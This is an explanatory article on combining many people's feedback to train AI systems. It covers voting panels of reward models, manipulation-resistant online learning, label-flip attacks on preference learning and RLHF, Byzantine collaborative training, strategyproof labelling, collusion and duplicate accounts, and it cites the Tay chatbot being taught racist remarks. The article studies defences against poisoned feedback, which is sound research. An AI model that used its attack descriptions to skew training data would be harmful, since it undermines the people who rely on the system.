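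Personal policies don't work when people must share one result, such as the length of a newsletter that everyone receives or the direction a shared robot turns. They can also narrow what people see. If Ben always gets long reports that match his views, he may never find out that a shorter one would suit him better or that a colleague reads the same figures differently. Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit personalisation for this reason.

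A developer can train several policies that together reflect the range of opinion, rather than a single policy or one for each person. The system can then offer a few different answers, choose between the policies at random, or draft a statement that people with different views could accept. Some methods first sort people into groups by demographics or past choices. Grouping requires less data from each person, but it can assign someone the preferences of a group they disagree with.

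### Voting again as preferences change

A policy trained once keeps the preferences of the people who trained it. Freedman's system instead keeps a separate reward model for each participant, and a panel of these models votes on candidate answers. To update it, the developer asks new participants a small set of questions, estimates how much weight each person gives to a set of shared scoring functions, and adds the resulting models to the panel. The scoring functions stay fixed, so an update requires far fewer resources than full retraining. People can also inspect the votes and change the voting rule.

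Freedman tested this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities she set by hand. The estimated reward models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time. For panels from a single century, the most frequently chosen answer was the same under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. For panels that mixed the centuries, this was true for only one question out of three. With so few questions, this is only an illustration, but it suggests the voting rule matters most when people disagree most.

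The panel can keep members from the last few rounds and drop older ones. Freedman proves a limit on how far the panel's values can be from those of the current population:

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (rounds kept − 1) × change per round ÷ 2

If values shift by at most 0.1 per round, keeping five rounds adds at most 0.2 to the distance, and keeping eleven adds at most 0.5. But a longer window gives a larger panel, which tends to reduce the sampling error. The main weakness is that the set of scoring functions is fixed, so if people start to care about something none of them measures, new weights cannot represent it.

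### Corrections from whoever is present

Most of these results assume that data collection ends before the preferences are combined. The Borda theorem requires the whole population's preferences on every pair. Ge and colleagues assume complete rankings from a fixed group, and Hollender and Kraiczy's positive result assumes evenly spread comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave continuous updating to future work. Freedman updates the panel, but in batches and with people recruited for the purpose.

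An assistant in daily use receives corrections from whoever is there, about whatever it has just produced, which makes cycles harder to notice. Suppose it serves the three people whose majority preferences form a cycle, and it starts with red. Two of them ask for green. After it switches, two ask for blue, and after the next switch, two ask for red again. A majority supports each change, but the assistant never settles. If it had each person's full ranking of the three colors at the start, it could have detected the cycle then.

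Satisfied people also tend to stay silent. If the newsletter is already 300 words long, only Ana and Ben will ask for changes. A learner that averages their requests will move the length towards 400 words, even though two of the three people would prefer 300 to 400. Chloe's silence is evidence that she likes the present length, but the learner doesn't record it.

A small team can avoid this if the assistant stores each person's latest preference and recomputes the result whenever one changes. Chloe's preference for 300 words then still counts while she is on holiday. If Ben later decides that 250 words are enough, the middle favourite becomes 250.

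This is impractical for a service with thousands of users who come and go, because the service learns only fragments of what each person wants. The developer can instead ask a random sample of users to compare several answers, including kinds the system does not currently produce.

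## What can a shared learner guarantee when it does not know whom to trust?

Asking a sample of users what they prefer works only if they answer honestly. Some may lie to promote a product or to spoil the results for others, and a service with thousands of users cannot check every answer. Researchers have worked out how much harm such people can do in *online learning*, where a program repeatedly makes a decision and observes the result. They measure the harm as *regret*, how much worse the program did over time than it would have done by always making the single choice that turned out best.

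### Shifting weight to what works

The basic problem is *prediction with expert advice*. An "expert" can be any source of suggestions, including a fixed option such as "write 300 words". In each round, the learner picks an option and then sees the *loss* of every option, a number that is higher for worse results. The standard method, the *multiplicative weights* update, gives each option a weight and picks options with probabilities equal to their weights. After each round, it updates the weights:

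new weight = old weight × (1 + ε × (average loss − this option's loss))

The average loss uses the current weights, and ε sets the step size. Weight moves from options that do worse than average to those that do better, so the weights still add up to 1.

Suppose the office assistant writes only for Chloe and chooses between 200, 300 and 600 words, which have losses of 0.5, 0 and 1. It starts with equal weights and a step size of 0.5. After one report, the weights are 33%, 42% and 25%. After five, 300 words has 73% of the weight and 600 words has 6%. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) show that many algorithms from different fields are versions of this method.

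*Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates the classic result that expected regret over T rounds with M options is at most on the order of √(T log M). Running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the bound by only 41%.

This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the losses, but those losses also determine which fixed choice counts as best. When the losses come from users, liars can change which option that is. Suppose 90 honest users report losses of 0 for template A and 0.1 for template B, while 10 hostile users report 1 for A and −1 for B. The totals are 10 for A and −1 for B, so a learner that pools all the reports settles on B, although every honest user prefers A. Christiano notes in *Manipulation-resistant online learning* that traditional learning algorithms give honest users almost no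 guarantee when others are manipulative.

### Pooling reports without trusting them

Honest users could protect themselves by learning alone, but each would then repeat mistakes others have already made. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) offers a way to share experience safely. In each round, one user picks an option, sees the losses of all the options and posts them on a public bulletin board. Dishonest users can post whatever they like. The aim is for any group of honest users to do nearly as well as if they had known one another from the start and chosen the single best option for their group.

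Nobody knows who belongs to such a group, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible group at once. A learner could keep a separate adviser for every pair of option and group, but 100 users can form about 10³⁰ groups. Christiano's algorithm instead learns, for each option, which users should receive it. For 100 users and 1,000 options, that takes only 100,000 numbers.

1. Each option has one shared weight, plus a *participation* number between 0 and 1 for each user.
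2. When a user arrives, the algorithm multiplies each option's shared weight by its participation for that user, and picks options in proportion to the results.
3. The user posts the losses. The algorithm works out each option's *advantage*, which is the average loss of its own choice minus the option's loss.
4. It updates both numbers, with δ and ε as step sizes:

new participation = old participation × (1 + δ × (1 − old participation) × advantage)

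new shared weight = old shared weight × (1 + ε × old participation × advantage)

Suppose a good template starts with a participation of 0.5 for every user, and δ is 0.5. Each report from an honest user gives it an advantage of 1, and each report from a hostile user gives it −1. After five reports from each, its participation is 0.95 for the honest user and 0.05 for the hostile one, so the hostile user's next report changes the template's shared weight only about 5% as much as the honest user's. The hostile user also gains little by praising a bad template, because its participation falls for every honest user who reports a large loss from it.

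This simple version can lower a template's shared weight even when nobody dislikes the template. If some users are indifferent to it, its advantage for them may be 1 in half their reports and −1 in the other half. With full participation and ε at 0.1, each such pair of reports multiplies the shared weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so a hundred pairs would remove nearly two-thirds of it. The full algorithm corrects this by adding a penalty for such swings when it updates participation. It also learns what share of users a template suits, whereas the simple version starts from one half.

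### How much honest users gain

Suppose each user makes *k* decisions, *h* users are honest, and they make up a share α of all users and decisions. Leaving out constant factors and some very slowly growing terms, the bounds on regret per honest user are:

- learning alone: √(k log M)
- perfect pooling among the honest users: √(k log M ÷ h)
- the robust algorithm, if α is above one half: √(k × (log M ÷ h + (1 − α) log(1 ÷ (1 − α))))
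- the robust algorithm, if α is below one half: √(k × (log M ÷ h + log(1 ÷ α)))

For 100 users and 1,000 options, natural logarithms give these values in units of √k.

| Honest users | Learning alone | Perfect pooling | Robust algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 2.63 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 2.63 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.86 | 2.71 |

On these figures, a user learning alone needs about 690 decisions to reduce average regret per decision to 0.1. With the robust algorithm, each user needs about 31 decisions if 90 users are honest and 195 if only 20 are. The missing constants make the absolute values unreliable, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparison.

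Most of the extra overhead with 20 honest users comes from the term log(1 ÷ α). No algorithm can avoid this overhead, because if 100 people form five groups of 20 with unrelated tastes, each person has to find out which group they belong to, even if everyone else's group is already known.

The algorithm doesn't need to determine whether the other 80 users are saboteurs or honest people with different tastes, because in either case their reports don't help predict what this group will like. The same guarantee can therefore hold for people who agree with Ana and for people who agree with Ben.

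### Conditions for the guarantee

Users need stable identities. If an attacker opens 900 new accounts that are as active as the others, the honest users go from 20 out of 100 to 20 out of 1,000, and their bound rises from 1.40 to 2.06. With 9,900 new accounts, the bound reaches 2.56, so pooling hardly helps.

Even with verified identities, a system can't always prevent harm while it finds out whom to avoid. Christiano's earlier *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) considers people who can do one another favours. If someone reports that a promised favour brought no benefit, outsiders can't tell whether it failed by chance, the giver lied about doing it, or the recipient is lying about the result. Over *k* interactions per user, Christiano's protocol limits the harm from each dishonest user to the order of k^(2/3). No protocol can reduce it below the order of √k in every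 case, because honest users need that much experience to identify a cheat statistically. For 1,000 interactions, k^(2/3) is 100 and √k is about 32.

The collaborative algorithm also needs the losses of all options, including those the user did not try. This is realistic for report length, because Ana's request for 200 words indicates roughly how much she would dislike 300 or 600, but her reaction to one layout is much weaker evidence about the others. Christiano left this case open, but expects total regret to grow at least as fast as the square root of rounds × users × available actions, unless the losses follow some random pattern. That is √(k × actions) per user, however many users there are.

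Finally, the guarantee covers each honest user's own results, but it does not give anyone a reason to be honest. The algorithm protects Chloe from Ben's reports by choosing different templates for Chloe and Ben, so it cannot pick one newsletter for both.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to rate every possible report. A *dueling bandit* is a learner that shows someone two options and observes which one they choose. It is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because the learner, like a gambler, finds out only about the options it tries. A *contextual* dueling bandit also uses features of the situation, such as the type of report. Like a reward model, it assumes that the chance of someone choosing an option depends on how much higher that option scores than the other.

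Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an attacker who sees both options and the person's honest choice before deciding whether to flip the label. If the attacker flips at most C of T labels, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

d√T ÷ κ + dC ÷ κ

Here *d* is the number of features, and κ is a lower limit on how steeply an answer's chance of being chosen rises with its lead. No algorithm can do much better in general.

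With 10,000 comparisons, √T is 100, so 100 flipped labels double the bound and 1,000 make it eleven times as large. Some earlier bounds for related problems multiplied C by √T, so 100 flips made them 100 times as large. Adding C to √T gives a much tighter bound, but it doesn't protect a learner from an attacker who never stops. If the attacker flips 1% of a million labels, C is 10,000 while √T is only 1,000, and the average regret per comparison no longer falls towards zero.

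The algorithm limits the harm by giving less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about. Otherwise, a lie about an unfamiliar kind of report could move the estimate a long way, whereas a lie about a familiar kind has less effect because there are already many earlier answers. The weight doesn't depend on who answered, so honest answers about unfamiliar reports count for less too.

People's choices also reveal less about scores when one answer is far ahead. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the curve's slope is 0.25 when two answers have equal scores but only 0.045 when one leads by 3. If such leads can occur, κ is at most 0.045, which makes the bound more than five times as large as with 0.25. Di and colleagues use a refined algorithm to remove κ from the √T term. This works because a learner that has found good answers mostly compares answers with similar scores. They can't remove κ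 from the term for flipped labels, because an attacker can wait for the comparisons where a flip does the most harm.

The developer must also guess how many lies to expect. If the algorithm allows for 100 lies, its guarantee holds only up to 100. Allowing for more raises the bound even if everyone is honest. An allowance of about √T adds no more to the bound than learning from honest people already does, but no algorithm can protect against many more lies than that without raising the bound further.

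### When people's mistakes become rarer

Honest people may make fewer mistakes as they discover what they want. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the error in comparison number *t* is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The total error over T comparisons then grows no faster than T^ρ, and regret grows with the larger of √T and T^ρ.

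If ρ is 0.5, people improve quickly enough that their mistakes don't change how fast regret grows. If ρ is 0.8, T^ρ is about 1,600 after 10,000 comparisons, compared with 100 for √T. Regret is much higher, but its average per comparison still falls towards zero. If ρ is 1, the average may not fall towards zero, because people's mistakes need not shrink at all.

Improvement in people's corrections helps by reducing the total error. For a given total, Cheng and colleagues found no sign that errors that fade over time are easier to handle than errors an attacker can place anywhere, since the lower bounds on regret are of the same order. They treat this as a hint because their setting differs from earlier ones. In theirs, the options vary continuously, as report length does, and an error shifts how much someone seems to like an option without necessarily changing their choice.

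These bounds also assume there is one true preference to learn. If Ana's wishes define it, every comparison in which Ben honestly prefers the longer report counts as an error, just as a lie would. When a quarter of a team's answers reflect a different taste, C is a quarter of T, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### What more people can and cannot correct

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much it helps to ask several people, or other sources of feedback, to compare the same two attempts. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the system's attempt with a reference attempt. Each source's probability of preferring the system's attempt may differ from the ideal probability by at most ω in total over all rounds. If the system already knows how its environment behaves, the best achievable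 regret scales roughly as √(K ÷ M) + ω.

| Sources | √(K ÷ M) for 10,000 rounds | Sum if ω is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 | 20 | 70 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 |

With more than about four sources, the shared limit of 50 matters more than random error. A learner that pools all the answers as if they were unbiased can have far higher regret, on the order of ω√K, which is 5,000 here.

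No number of sources can remove ω. Suppose, for example, that one option would ideally beat the reference in 50.5% of comparisons and another in 50%, but every source answers as if both were at 50%. The deviation over 10,000 rounds is at most 50. The learner can't tell the options apart, so on average it picks the worse one half the time, which gives a regret of about 25.

Shi and colleagues protect the learner by giving less weight to uncertain rounds. Their algorithm does not learn which people are unreliable, and ω has to cover the worst source. One person who lies in every round can therefore make the guarantee useless, even if everyone else is honest.

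Lies also do more damage when a system has to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average result in the worst share of cases. Focusing on the worst 10% multiplies the ordinary learning term in their bound by about 3.2 and the term for flipped labels by 10. In experiments with four kinds of attack, weighting comparisons by uncertainty led to lower regret than an unweighted robust method.

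Most of this work concerns systems that keep learning as answers arrive. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead considers training on a fixed set of comparisons. It notes that existing defences mainly address random noise and changes in the data, and proposes methods that also withstand a limited number of deliberately flipped preference labels.

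Other researchers have studied how to pool experience when tastes differ and feedback is limited. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) groups users with similar preferences so they can learn from each other's comparisons. In *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive how the best achievable regret depends on the number of users, the number of rounds and how much the users differ. In *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2024), several learners with overlapping options cooperate even though some of the rewards they observe are false. These settings are closer to that of an assistant that receives feedback only on drafts it has written. But Huang and colleagues assume that users' preferences are related through one statistical model, and a saboteur has no reason to give feedback that fits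 it.

### When everyone has to share one model

Participants can tolerate fewer hostile members if they must all end up with the same model. Hospitals, for example, can use *collaborative machine learning* to train a model together by exchanging changes to its weights while keeping their patients' data private. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, whether because of a fault, a hacker or its owner's intentions.

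*Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* (El-Mhamdi, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) studies shared learning without a trusted central server. It proves that this kind of learning is equivalent to a simpler task, in which each participant starts with a list of numbers and the honest participants must all end up with nearly the same list, close to the average of their starting lists.

With *n* participants, of whom *f* are Byzantine, this guarantee requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1. The Byzantine participants may never send their messages, so an honest participant must act on *n* − *f* messages, of which *f* may still be false. The honest messages outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, which means *n* must be greater than 3*f*. Among 100 participants, at most 33 can be Byzantine, or 16 for an algorithm that gets closer to the honest average. Both cases also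 require a way to verify who sent each message.

One of the algorithms repeatedly discards extreme values and averages the rest. Suppose three honest assistants propose 200, 300 and 600 words, and a hostile one proposes 10,000. A plain average gives 2,775. Dropping the highest and lowest values first gives 450, while the average of the three honest proposals is 367. If the hostile assistant proposed 0 instead, the result would be 250. The hostile assistant can shift the result further when the honest assistants disagree more.

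By contrast, Christiano's algorithm can still help 20 honest users among 80 hostile ones, because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

Large networks often save time by having each participant contact only a few others. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) has participants pull updates from a few random peers, and describes the number of attackers each might meet as a central difficulty. If 10 of 100 participants are hostile and an honest one contacts five others at random each round, most of those five will be hostile in only about 0.7% of rounds. Over 200 rounds, though, the chance that this happens at least once is about 75%.

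### Those with the most to learn

A limit on the number of hostile participants does not help anyone recognise a harmful contribution. Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that the people who gain most from pooling are the least able to recognise harmful contributions. They examine filters that reject updates too far from a reference, such as the average update, and filters that test how an update affects the model's performance on a participant's own data.

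A participant who still needs others' help cannot have a distance filter that perfectly separates good updates from bad ones. With such a filter, the participant could generate updates, keep those that passed and solve the task alone. Testing updates has a similar limit. For example, a hospital with few cases of a disease cannot reliably check a model's diagnosis of it. In the office, a newcomer who has never written an incident report would gain most from colleagues' corrections but could not tell which were wrong.

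Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance filters on images of handwritten digits, with 18 honest participants and two attackers. When participants had different kinds of data, the filters prevented learning but did not stop the attack. A looser limit on one filter let participants learn quickly, but the attackers gained almost complete control within 50 rounds. A tight limit slowed the attack but also stopped honest participants from learning. When the filter set its limit from the variation among updates, attackers could almost triple the limit by sending updates that increased that variation.

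Another experiment used medical records to predict diabetes, with two attackers among ten participants. When the researchers checked the predictions, they found that the models had diagnosed nobody with diabetes, even though the final error rate of 32% matched the best result in the study they were reproducing.

These findings are compatible with the regret bounds, which allow some harm while honest users discover whose reports to ignore. That harm may be acceptable when choosing advertisements but not when diagnosing patients. The users in Christiano's model also see their true losses after every decision, whereas a doctor may not find out for years that a diagnosis was wrong.

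Sometimes a learner never gets the evidence it needs. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) constructs two environments that produce identical public records for a team with one compromised member. The learner has no ordinary regret in either environment. But in at least one of them, its expected regret on a separate measure of security is at least half the number of rounds, even if it knows which member is compromised. More data of the same kind would not help, so the developer would need evidence from outside that record.

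## Can people be given a reason to correct honestly?

People can still gain by giving false feedback even when the harm it does is limited. Many who misstate their wishes exaggerate to offset the opposite requests they expect from others, not because they have anything against their colleagues. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. Under such a rule, Ben has no reason to work out how the assistant combines requests, and the assistant can take his request at face value.

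### Exaggerating to move the newsletter

The mean of Ana's 200 words, Chloe's 300 and Ben's 600 is about 367. If the assistant sets the newsletter's length to the mean, Ben can get his 600 by asking for 1,300. The rule that moves the length halfway to each request is just as easy to exploit, since a single request for 1,000 words raises a 200-word newsletter to 600.

The others can exaggerate too. If the assistant accepts requests from 0 to 1,000 words, Ana and Chloe will ask for 0 and Ben for 1,000, which gives 333 words. None of them can do better by changing only their own request. If the assistant accepts requests up to 2,000 words, Ana and Chloe still ask for 0, but Ben asks for 1,800 and gets exactly 600, so the length now depends on the limit on requests.

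The median of the three honest requests is 300, and it stays there even if Ben asks for a larger number. He could move it only by asking for less than 300, which would make the newsletter even shorter. Ana could move it only by asking for more than 300, which would make the newsletter longer when she wants it shorter. Chloe already has the length she wants. In general, people who misstate their preference can only move the median further from what they want.

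This argument, which goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin's work in 1980, requires *single-peaked* preferences. Each person must have one favourite length and like other lengths less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose instead that Ben's second choice is a 200-word digest, because he finds 300 words too long to skim and too short to be useful. He can lower the median to 200 by asking for 200, which gets him a length he likes better than the one he would get by asking for his real favourite.

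### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Page layouts have no natural order, so there is no median layout. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no voting rule can fully make up for this. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rule, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking, is to always choose one particular person's favourite. Arrow's theorem is a separate result about combining rankings consistently.

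Suppose seven colleagues vote on layouts A, B and C, with ties going to the earlier letter. Three vote for A, three for B and one for C, so A wins. If the person who voted for C prefers B to A, they would get a better result by falsely voting for B. With only two options, nobody gains by voting falsely in a majority vote, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

Gibbard's version also covers procedures without ballots, so replacing votes with pushes or edits does not avoid the problem. In 1978 he extended it to rules that use chance. The simplest strategyproof rule of this kind is a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person's name and follows that person's request. No one gains by lying, because a person's request counts only if their name is drawn, and then they get what they asked for.

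These theorems prove that someone can profit from lying in at least one situation, which may be rare or hard to recognise.

### One liar among the labellers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training on comparisons between answers. Each labeller scores answers by a private weighted sum of features. A strategic labeller chooses as if their own weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if choosing honestly gives each labeller a policy that scores at least as well on average, by their true weights, as choosing dishonestly would, whatever the other labellers do.

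Methods that estimate each labeller's weights and add up the scores fail this test. The paper's counterexample also works with two newsletter templates, where Ben cares only about figures and Chloe cares only about plain language.

| Template | Figures | Plain language | Ben's true score | Chloe's score | Total if Ben is honest | Total if Ben lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
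| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ben pretends to dislike plain language as much as he likes figures. His claimed score for A falls to 0, so B wins and his true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same trick works against a method that protects the worst-off labeller, because Ben can make himself look worst off.

The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. In another example, everyone except one labeller benefits from option A. Option B gives that labeller a tiny benefit and the others nothing, but it has a lot of a feature nobody cares about. If the labeller pretends to care about this feature, the labeller gets B and the group loses nearly all of its benefit. This is a worst case, in which the liar claims to care as strongly as all the others combined.

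Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers and no further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie (a strategyproof method) will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1 point to them and nothing to anyone else, and share a second choice worth 0.99 points to each. The second choice gives 9.9 points in total. Letting one labeller decide is strategyproof but gives only 1 point, even if that labeller is chosen at random.

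The paper's own method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, avoids this limit by narrowing the problem. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.

1. The method estimates each labeller's weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights and works out how far the margins of error could shift it.
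3. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If Ana shares Chloe's taste, the three weights on plain language are 0, 1 and 1. Ben can change his from 0 to −1, but the median stays at 1.

The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. An assistant can add charts without changing its tone, but adding detail almost always adds length. Even with independent features, labellers can still gain by lying because of estimation errors. The most anyone can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it, provided they cover the range of things the policy might do.

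The bound on lost quality has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second shrinks with more comparisons but grows with the number of labellers, so doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it the same. The first part assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group, which may not hold when preferences are lopsided. If six in ten labellers mildly dislike charts and four in ten love them, the median weight on charts is negative and the average is positive, however many labellers take part.

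### When ordinary training rewards lies

If developers simply pool everyone's comparisons, as they usually do, whether lying pays depends on how the system uses the resulting scores.

If the system always gives the top-scoring answer, people can benefit from lying about their preferences. Among the five people who chose a colour, red had 7 wins and blue 6, although three of the five ranked blue first. If two of those three pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins and blue leads with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats labellers as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

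*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which labellers cannot gain by answering dishonestly. Labellers must choose without random errors, the deployed model must face the same questions they did, and a weighted sum of features must describe everyone's preferences. The model must also keep varying its answers as the fitted scores predict. Its average effect on each person is then the same as if it answered every question by copying a randomly drawn labeller. Each question has only two possible answers, so a false vote can only help the answer the voter likes less. The guarantee does not cover a model that further training has pushed towards always giving the top answer.

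Copying a random labeller can give poor results if a few people feel strongly and most mildly disagree, because the system will usually follow the mild majority. In theory, any share of total satisfaction could be lost this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But with the chatbot answers, some people did worse than if a coin toss had settled every question.

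### Rewarding accurate predictions

If the system can later check who was right, it can reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask labellers in each round how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that one answer will prove better than another. The system trains on a weighted average of their reports and then observes which answer its customers prefer, recorded as 1 or 0. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the system updates it:

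new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Suppose Ben believes the first answer has a 60% chance of winning. If he reports 0.6, his expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, reporting 0.8 to 0.28 and reporting 1 to 0.40. Reporting his true belief always gives the smallest expected error and therefore the largest expected weight. Each round's result also multiplies all his later weights, so honesty maximises his long-run influence.

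Whether people benefit from reporting honestly depends on the exact formula used to weight their reports. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) describe a rule that gives a weight of 1 to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to one within 0.5, and 0 to any other. Ben's honest report of 0.6 would get an average weight of 0.3, but a false report of 0.8 would get 0.6. They also prove that Hedge, a common method that shrinks weights exponentially with error, rewards exaggeration.

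Even the median is not strategyproof if people want something other than a result close to their own view. In the 2024 paper, each labeller wants the system to select their own report. Under a median rule, they all end up reporting the same number, which may not be what any of them believes.

With accuracy-based weights, the system's average regret per round is at most 3√(ln N ÷ 2T) for N labellers and T rounds. For five labellers, this bound is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. A system that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25, so the bound guarantees nothing useful after 100 rounds, which is almost two years of weekly updates. Results were better in simulations, where the best of five labellers of very different accuracy had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

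All this requires an outcome the system can observe. The 2026 paper uses traffic measurements from road sensors, which arrive too late to replace people's reports but in time to score them. Occasional faults do limited harm, because if the check is wrong at most 5% of the time, the best-scoring lie differs from the truth by at most 0.05.

The office assistant could score a prediction that a client will send a report back, but no later event will show whether Ben was right to want 600 words. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage people to give honest opinions when nobody can immediately observe the truth. Some of these schemes reward matching answers, which can also reward copying, as Legion's bonus did.

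Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labellers care about the final policy, not about their own weight, as Hao and Duan assume. Ben may want long reports even though he knows that customers prefer short ones. He might then accept less influence next month in return for longer reports now, and in the last round he has no future influence to lose.

### Learning from people's own work

A lie can also directly harm the person who tells it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that act for several people with different wishes and must learn those wishes from what people do. In its bandit example, each person repeatedly chooses between options and gets whatever the chosen option is worth to them. The robot sees the choices but not their value. It then takes over and picks the option that the largest number of people chose most often.

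Suppose Ana, Chloe and Ben each write their own newsletter for ten weeks before the assistant takes over. Ana likes short ones and Chloe medium ones. To Ben, a long newsletter is worth 0.5, a medium one 0.4 and a short one 0.1. If everyone writes what they like, the three lengths tie and the assistant picks one at random, which is worth 0.33 to Ben on average. If he writes medium newsletters in six of the ten weeks, medium wins and he gets 0.4.

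Ben loses 0.1 in each of the six weeks by keeping up this pretence, or 0.6 in total. He then gains about 0.067 from each newsletter the assistant later writes, so he comes out ahead only if it writes more than nine. Over a year of weekly newsletters, he would gain about 3.5. The trial period would have to last 68 weeks for this lie to stop benefiting him, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

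Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, prove that people have no reason to mislead the robot if they care enough about the direct results of their own work compared with what the robot does later. They also calculate the effect of caring less than this when three people vote on three options. If votes are only announcements, a third of possible preferences can give a person a reason to lie. If people care about their own work as much as the robot's, the share falls to a ninth.

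People can also mislead a learning system with almost no consequences for themselves. In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such messages.

Even when people choose honestly, their choices may not reveal a good compromise. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People then choose their next-best option each time, which reveals their full rankings.

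### Collusion

Strategyproofness means that no one can gain by lying alone. For a single quantity and single-peaked preferences, the median also withstands groups that lie together, as Hao and Duan note in their 2026 paper. Ben could raise the newsletter above 300 words only if Ana or Chloe also asked for more than 300. Whoever helped him would be worse off, so he would have to offer something in return.

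When there are several questions, people can gain by trading votes across them. Suppose Ana badly wants a summary page and slightly dislikes charts, while Ben badly wants charts and slightly dislikes the summary page. Chloe wants neither. If everyone votes honestly, the majority rejects both. If Ana and Ben each vote for both, both pass, which leaves Ana and Ben happier and Chloe worse off. The same trade works under the method that takes a median for each feature.

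Under a random dictatorship, an agreement can even be good for everyone. The two people with a shared second choice would average 0.3 each if they reported their favourites, but 0.4 each if both named the middle option. The agreement is fragile, though, because either of them could raise their own average to 0.5 by breaking it.

Hao and Duan's weights prevent partners from vouching for each other, since only the observed outcome determines accuracy. But partners can build up weight through honest predictions and then use it together in a round that matters to them. Where people do some of the work themselves, Ben can look for a colleague who has little preference about the length they write. That colleague loses very little by pretending, and Ben can return the favour later.

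### Several accounts

Duplicate accounts are a bigger threat because Ben does not need a partner. The table shows what happens to the newsletter if all his accounts ask for 600 words.

| Ben's accounts | Mean | Median | Chance of drawing Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 367 | 300 | 33% |
| 2 | 425 | between 300 and 600 | 50% |
| 3 | 460 | 600 | 60% |
| 10 | 542 | 600 | 83% |

Using the median protects Ana and Chloe until Ben has more accounts than the two of them combined, at which point the result is whatever he wants. When a system is trained on pooled comparisons, every extra account adds influence. If one of 100 equally active labellers opens 19 more accounts, that person supplies 17% of the comparisons instead of 1%. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set people's influence, often without meaning to, when they choose who joins the labelling pool.

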